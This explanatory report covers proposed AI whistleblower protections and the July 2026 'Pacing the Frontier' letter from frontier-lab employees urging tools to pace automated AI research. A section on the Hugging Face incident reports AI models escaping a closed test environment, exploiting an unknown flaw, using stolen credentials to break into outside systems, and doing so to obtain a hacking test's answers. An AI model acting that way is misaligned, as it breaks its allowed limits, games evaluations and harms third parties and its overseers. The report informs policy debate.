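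Warren and Trahan wrote in August 2024 that Microsoft had denied testing GPT-4 in India, then reversed itself after press scrutiny. If they were right, Microsoft's admission came within about two months of Kokotajlo's public allegation, well before the New Yorker investigation of April 2026.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025 with three Democrats, including Schatz, and two other Republicans. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors, whatever their job. A billing employee who hears about a dangerous test from a colleague would qualify, though she probably isn't a covered employee under California's SB 53.

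The bill as introduced protects three kinds of report:

1. *A security weakness* that could let somebody steal or otherwise acquire AI technology at or beyond the state of the art. Saunders's claim that hundreds of engineers could have taken GPT-4 would fit.
2. *A violation of federal law* connected with AI. A company that breaks SB 53 is not breaking federal law, so a report of that alone would not count.
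3. *A failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger* that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. This covers dangers that break no law, which was the gap the June signers had complained about.

For the third kind, the employee has to report that the company handled a danger badly, and reporting the danger alone may not be enough. The engineer whose company adds weak safeguards to a model that can plan cyberattacks would say that the response wasn't appropriate, while the company would say that it did respond. She doesn't have to be right, because the bill protects her if she reasonably believes that her report describes such a failure. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, describes the requirement as good faith, but the bill's text is stricter, since an honest fear with no reasonable basis would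 not qualify.

The engineer could take her report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress, her supervisor or a colleague with the power to act on it. Employees have no similar protection if they go to the press.

If the company punished her, she would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the secretary did not decide the case within 180 days, she could take it to federal court and ask for a jury. If she won, she would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation for other damages, including legal costs. If she earned $400,000 a year and the case took 18 months, she would have lost $600,000 in pay, and the company would owe her $1.2 million before interest and other damages. The bill doesn't mention equity, which can be worth far more than salary at these companies, so she would have to recover any lost shares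 as part of her other damages.

The bill also bans discrimination in the terms of "post-employment", so a company would probably break the law if it barred a former employee from tender offers because she had gone to a regulator. But the bill offers whistleblowers no share of any fine, so it gives them less reason to come forward than the SEC's award programme does.

Under the bill, no contract could waive these rights, and a company could not require an employee to go through private arbitration before seeking help from the government. Had it been law in 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements could not have waived them. The bill would still let a company ask departing staff never to criticise it in public, as long as they remained free to make protected reports.

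That limit matters in Kokotajlo's case, which advocates use most often to explain why the law is needed. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) begin *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* with Kokotajlo, who risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to promise lifelong silence. They argue that Congress should expand the current proposals. As introduced, the bill would have protected him if he had told a senator about the GPT-4 test in India, but it wouldn't have protected his right to criticise OpenAI in public, which he had refused to give up.

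Sayidali and her co-authors also describe a case from January 2026, when OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with it. She denies the charge. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the bill would make such disputes easier to test. Its burden of proof comes from the law that protects airline whistleblowers and is much the same for the company as under SB 53. The bill might also cover her child safety concerns, as a danger to public safety or health, whereas SB 53 deals mainly with catastrophes.

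The bill's text doesn't mention the employees' letters, but its link to the June letter is well documented. Grassley cited the June letter in his own letter to OpenAI, and his office referred to that letter when it promoted the bill. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a 2025 press release from his office, also mentioned the "over a dozen" employees who had spoken out in June 2024, but didn't name their letter. It announced that 22 groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, were backing the bill.

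### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires frontier AI companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it has no whistleblower section. Employees must instead rely on the state's general labour law, which protects current and former employees who reasonably believe that their employer's conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the conduct breaks no rule. The law covers reports to supervisors and public bodies, but not to the press.

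Illinois has also passed a frontier safety law, SB 315. The state's general whistleblower statute has covered good-faith reports of similar dangers since 2025. Employees in both states can therefore report some dangers that break no law, and unlike under SB 53, they don't have to show that they work on safety. It isn't clear whether the 2024 letters influenced either state's AI law.

The European Union instead extended its 2019 whistleblower directive to cover breaches of the AI Act, its main law on AI. European employees can sometimes go to the press, as OpenAI acknowledges in its policy, but they generally have to be reporting a breach of EU law. The Act lets them report more safety concerns because it requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A company that ignored a dangerous test result might therefore be breaking the law, and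 an employee could report it. Legislators settled these rules before June 2024, so the rules were not a response to the employees' letters.

### What could happen to the federal bill

The Senate sent the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on the day Grassley introduced it. According to BillTrack50, that was still the last recorded action a year later, although Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, had joined the sponsors. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that the bill was still pending on 5 November. Unless Congress passes it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

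Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections. Incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Chairs can usually issue subpoenas, so they could demand the documents that OpenAI didn't give Grassley's staff in 2024.

Another proposal could weaken the protections employees already have. In June 2026, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who also co-sponsors the House whistleblower bill, published a draft AI package that would override for three years many state laws on how companies build AI models. It would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to Trahan's office, as cited in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The federal duties Saxena describes include safety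 plans, incident reports and outside reviews. If Congress replaced SB 53 in full without also passing whistleblower protections, California employees could lose the right they gained in January 2026 to report a catastrophic danger.

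## How does the July 2026 letter, backed by the signers' employers, differ from the 2024 letters?

In 2025, former OpenAI employees fought the company's plan to restructure, which in its first version would have ended the non-profit's control of the business. In April, twelve of them, including Kokotajlo, Saunders, Hilton and Wainwright, asked the court hearing Musk's lawsuit to accept a brief against the plan. Markov's declaration about Altman accompanied the brief. Later that month, several former employees joined academics and campaigners in an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the restructuring. OpenAI announced in May that the non-profit would keep control, and it completed a revised restructuring in October after both attorneys general agreed not to oppose it. Like the August 2024 letter, these were complaints about one company from people who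 had left it.

The next big letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came from people who still worked at the companies. It appeared on 28 July 2026 with 1,134 signatures, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Encode had been a sponsor of SB 1047 under its earlier name, Encode Justice.

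The statement is a few sentences long and contains one request. The signers asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that the world would need to pace automated AI development. In automated AI development, AI systems do the research and engineering that produce the next, more capable AI systems. If each generation builds its successor faster than people could, progress might speed up sharply, a process known as *recursive self-improvement*.

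### "Close to automating AI research"

The July 2026 signers wrote that the leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research." The claim is undated and hedged, but it is more specific than the September 2024 warning about risks that "may soon" arrive, because it refers to a specific milestone.

The 2026 letter is also a claim about what the companies believe, and some of the signers were in a very good position to know, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and several Anthropic co-founders. Readers of the 2024 letters had to guess whether an employee had seen something the managers would deny, but readers of this one don't. The companies could still be wrong, and they have commercial reasons to think their products are about to become extremely powerful.

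Some employees described their own work in comments beside their names. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the early stage of model training at Anthropic, wrote that the models do more of the work every month, including designing and analysing experiments. His colleague Alex Cloud wrote that he had written his own code a year earlier, but now gives Claude instructions and it runs the experiments. Both men still decide what to work on, so neither describes research without people.

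The commenters also disagree about timing. An anonymous Anthropic employee wrote that people inside the companies are debating whether AI will be advancing itself beyond human control "in two years or four." Michael Tontchev of Meta expected superhuman AI within three to ten years. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet.

Later events fit "close" reasonably well but haven't confirmed it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that OpenAI said on 6 September it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". At the end of November, Amodei wrote that AI still could not build its own successor, though it might be able to "in the near future".

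### Why the signers didn't ask anyone to slow down

In the July 2026 letter, employees wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" and asked for help to create that option. CNN's report, Gold (2026), *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, opened with the incorrect claim that they had urged the government to slow AI development.

In her comment, Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called deliberate pacing a heavy-handed measure that the world may never need and that could do more harm than good if governments designed it badly. For that reason she favored starting early, since nobody can safely invent such a system in the middle of a crisis.

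The signers' reason for going to the government was that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios compared this to the prisoner's dilemma in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Suppose there are only two companies, and each scores the possible outcomes like this:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **We slow down** | 2 | 0 |
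| **We race** | 3 | 1 |

A company does better by racing whether its rival slows down (3 against 2) or races (1 against 0). Both companies reason this way, so both race and get 1, although each would get 2 if both slowed down. A promise to slow down doesn't solve the problem if neither company can tell whether the other is keeping it. But if each can quickly see when its rival starts racing again and do the same, breaking the promise wins only a short lead before both are back at 1. The "technical tools" in the request would presumably include ways to check whether a rival is racing.

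Antitrust law is another obstacle, because rivals who agree among themselves to slow down may break it. Stephanie Chan of Google raised this in her comment, as did OpenAI researcher Geoff Penington in a post about signing.

### A week after the Hugging Face disclosure

OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's account that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model broke out of a closed test environment. They used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI said the models were after the answers to ExploitGym, a hacking test it was giving them. Axios names a second victim, Modal Labs.

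The signers did not mention the attack in the joint statement, but Song cited ExploitGym as evidence that AI agents can now exploit real software flaws, and Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, called the break-in a "clear and undeniable warning sign". People who signed in July were reacting to what OpenAI had described as an attack by two models. A month later, METR found that about 700 agents had taken part.

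Some of the thinking behind the letter predates the attack. On 4 June, Anthropic had called for a way to coordinate a pause and disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code. In the attack, the models were cheating on a test, not building a successor, so it wasn't an example of recursive self-improvement. But it made it harder to argue that companies can always control the systems they already have.

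### Who signed, and how many

The number of signatures rose from 1,134 at launch to 1,324 by 2 August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). By then Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI without criticising it publicly, had signed.

The researcher Andrew Trask estimated each company's share on the evening of 28 July, in a post that Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces:

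| Company | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are rough because Trask counted signers by searching the web page for company names, and LinkedIn counts depend on who keeps a profile up to date. The Google share is less reliable still, because the 10,219 seems to be the staff of Google DeepMind, while the 199 signers include people from other parts of Google, such as a security executive at Google Cloud. The true share is therefore lower, both at DeepMind and across Google as a whole.

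Even so, far more employees signed in 2026 than in 2024. Fifteen OpenAI employees signed the September 2024 statement, and 330 were on the 2026 launch list. The number of signers rose from 19 to 191 at Google and from 3 to 62 at Meta. The companies have grown since 2024, but not by ten or twenty times. Zvi noted that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, was the one conspicuous absence.

As in 2024, most employees didn't sign. Senior people were much more likely to sign, which Zvi attributed to the organisers focusing on them.

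Several of the 2024 signers also signed the 2026 letter. Neel Nanda signed again as a Google employee. Saunders and Ziegler, who signed the Right to Warn letter as former OpenAI employees, signed this one as Anthropic employees. So did Jan Leike and Chris Olah, who had both supported SB 1047. Kokotajlo wasn't eligible because he no longer works at a frontier AI company, but he said the news was a large part of why he had become more hopeful about how governments and companies would handle AI.

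Joshua Achiam signed *Pacing the Frontier*, though he had criticised the Right to Warn letter because he feared it would lead employees to disclose confidential information. Signing *Pacing the Frontier* did not require employees to disclose anything.

### What signing cost

| | June 2024 | August 2024 | September 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signers | 13 current and former employees | 2 former employees | About 120 current and former employees | 1,134 employees at launch |
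| Anonymous | 6 | None | Some | 267 |
| Employers | OpenAI accepted none of the requests | OpenAI opposed the bill | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter |
| Request to | AI companies | California officials | California's governor | US government |
| Main risk to signers | Losing a job or equity | A dispute over confidentiality | Contradicting an employer in public | Small at OpenAI and Anthropic, less clear elsewhere |
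| What signers revealed | No specific incident | Specific accusations, mostly from public sources | Nothing new | What the companies believe about automating research |

Every current OpenAI employee who signed the June 2024 letter did so anonymously. OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer signed the July 2026 letter by name. An employee takes little risk by signing after the boss, so by the reasoning in the earlier probability example, most of the 2026 signatures are weak evidence of whether the signer has seen anything secret.

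About a quarter of the signers still chose to be anonymous. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a launch-day copy of the list on GitHub, shows that dozens of them worked at Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed. Fear of their employer would be an odd reason for those signers to stay anonymous, and some people may not want strangers to find their names on a controversial list.

That explanation may fit Meta better. On the day its AI chief scientist signed, Mark Zuckerberg said that rival labs' talk about AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Meta declined to comment on the letter. Google said only that it was "committed to developing AI safely and securely", Metz and Ghaffary reported in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. Two of the four main employers backed the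 letter, and the other two took no position.

Employees were also freer to criticise their employers than in 2024. Swante Scholz of Google wrote under his own name that he worried his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe more likely. Nanda, the only current employee to sign the 2024 Right to Warn letter by name, had made no such complaint.

*Pacing the Frontier* does not ask the signers' employers for anything. It contains none of the four principles of 2024 and does not mention confidentiality agreements or whistleblowers. An engineer who knows that her company has misdescribed a test result gains no protection from her chief executive's signature on a letter about international coordination.

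### Doubts among the signers

Achiam wrote that he didn't know what form the tools should take, or whether automated research was the right thing to pace, and he hoped the rules would not be "expansive or excessive". Press coverage of his comments didn't go beyond these reservations, but he also wrote that many frontier capabilities could be used for harm as well as good in a way that "may justify pacing at this point", which goes further than the joint statement.

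Danny Sawyer, a senior research scientist at Google, expected pacing to be extremely difficult and thought a careless attempt could do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a researched plan to a sudden reaction to a crisis.

Others wanted much more. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on AI development. David Clyde, also at OpenAI, feared every path he could see that did not include a negotiated slowdown soon. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that the signers he had spoken to "don't want a pause", which may be true of most signers but not all.

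### Did they understate the danger?

Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, went through the statement clause by clause in a post that Zvi reproduces. He objected to the signers' opening statement that a better future is "not guaranteed". He said experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2 to 20% or more than 90%, and that officials would close a bridge at once if engineers disagreed like that about its safety. He was harshest about the phrase "To realize AI's potential", which he said assumed that AI was a good thing that needed only a little extra care.

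He also thought "emerging risks" was ambiguous, because a reader might take it to mean models that break out of test environments, while a signer might mean machines that replace humanity. And he didn't see how "security measures" would contain a self-improving superintelligence. He would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control.

Zvi preferred Soares's sentence but thought the word "stop" would have lost the organisers many signatures. He thought the ambiguity was deliberate and correct, because it let people with very different estimates of the danger support the same request.

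The June 2024 signers wrote openly about human extinction. The 2026 signers, almost ninety times as many, wrote about systems developing beyond "our ability to understand or control" them. At least some of them feared much worse. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and signed in July, wrote in September that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. So a public statement by a thousand employees of rival companies is a poor guide to how worried the most worried of them are.

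Hubinger was supporting Jacob Coxon, another July signer, who announced on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic. Coxon wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly." That is as blunt as anything Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote in August 2024, months after leaving OpenAI.

### Does it serve the companies?

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, made a simple accusation: "It is their company. They could just stop." The Next Web also reports a more cynical charge, that large companies ask for safety rules to keep smaller competitors out.

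There is some reason for suspicion. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, so it wasn't entirely the staff's own work. The request also required nothing of the companies, since the government would do all the work. Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who sponsored the state's frontier safety law, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states.

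The reply to Sinofsky is in the table of scores above, since one company that stops will not slow its rivals. That reply is weaker for short pauses, because OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack and kept its position among its rivals.

The accusation about shutting out competitors is harder to settle. An equal slowdown by every leading company could keep the leaders in front, but it could also give other companies time to catch up. The signers also asked for tools that would apply to the most advanced developers, meaning their own employers. The company's motives may be mixed, but some signers had thought about this problem. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement conflicted because he firmly opposed *regulatory capture*, in which companies bend rules to their own benefit. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, a smaller AI company, wrote that many plans for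 a slowdown would concentrate power in a few hands, and he signed partly to get work started on better ones.

### Would China overtake a slower United States?

The economist Christian Catalini doubted that China would hold back just because American companies did, The Next Web reported. The signers' request for an international effort addresses that concern, but an agreement could take years or never happen.

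Others have since argued that the United States could slow down alone and stay ahead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December, estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American companies closely, for example through *distillation* (training a model on a stronger model's answers). So if American companies held back new models for six extra months, Chinese companies would also wait about six months longer for new models to learn from, and the gap might barely change. Limits on computing power would take away a sizable part of the American lead, but probably not all of it.

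These are one analyst's estimates, but they show that "China won't wait" does not by itself rule out slowing down, because China's speed depends partly on America's.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and the government said

OpenAI wrote that AI development may at some point accelerate so much "that the world will need to pace" it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Altman said he had already discussed the need with White House officials. Anthropic said its own research pointed to the need for such tools.

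The signers tried to make their request easy for the White House to accept by describing it as "building on work already underway to monitor frontier model releases". The administration had indeed been intervening in releases. Over the previous two months it had forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks and had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6. Soares thought the signers' wording let the companies pretend they had things under control, while Zvi read it as a pitch to the administration. Engadget's *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* doubted that the pitch would work, given how belligerent the government had been towards international collaboration.

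The White House doesn't seem to have answered the letter directly, and the administration's comments in the following weeks were discouraging. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September that "we can't pause" because China wouldn't. Later that month President Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy", according to an Associated Press report summarised in Mediafax's *Liderii din domeniul tehnologiei solicită reglementarea inteligenței artificiale*. Vice President JD Vance was cautious, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, largely deferred to the White House. Democrats in Congress pressed for a stronger response, and Representative Ted Lieu linked the letter to a proposed bill for an AI "kill switch".

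State lawmakers, by contrast, urged the companies to start without the government help that employees had asked for. On 3 September the sponsors of the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, including Wiener, published a joint statement asking the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, with terms that the companies would negotiate together and independent parties could verify. The lawmakers did not see this as a replacement for government action, but they expected AI to move faster than governments. The OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, now at Thinking Machines, had also suggested in his comment on the letter that the companies start without government help.

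### From an option to a plan

By September the companies' leaders had gone further than the letter. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to slow their rollout of ever more powerful tools, and other company leaders backed him (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*).

There is agreement on the principle of pacing but not on the details. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, published in November, Leicht (2026) called the consensus fragile and complained that nobody knew what pacing would involve. Critics could therefore attack plans nobody had proposed, and supporters could promise benefits that no real plan would deliver.

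Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project has tried to fill the gap with *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published eight days after the letter. The paper defines pacing as controlling when AI systems above a certain capability level are developed in a particular place. It suggests starting with American rules and extending them abroad later, the reverse of the order the signers had in mind.

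In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), the same group offered a more concrete scheme:

1. Each company regularly reports how it divides its computing power, and an independent auditor checks the report.
2. A rule limits the share that goes to making models more capable.
3. The company moves the rest to other work, such as serving customers or safety research.

In their example, the change cuts the share of a company's computing power spent on improving capabilities from 64% to 19% and raises the share spent on customers from 19% to 51%. Larsen and Dean estimated that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay runaway AI progress by about a year, which they thought would probably not be enough. The scheme is an example of what a "technical tool" might be, since the audit would let each company see whether its rivals were keeping to the limit.

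Anthropic took steps of its own on 30 November, when Amodei published a second essay. The company delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January. It also said it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei asked Congress to require a similar wait of 60 to 90 days from every frontier AI company. Zvi notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also opposed a broad federal override of state AI laws.

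Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is scathing about this. Anthropic had listed its shares eleven days earlier, outsiders had never seen the original training date, and the company itself decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day wait. The post nevertheless accepts that some delay took place, because Anthropic had disclosed one in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Its strongest criticism, about verification, is close to Hilton's June 2024 complaint about voluntary commitments.
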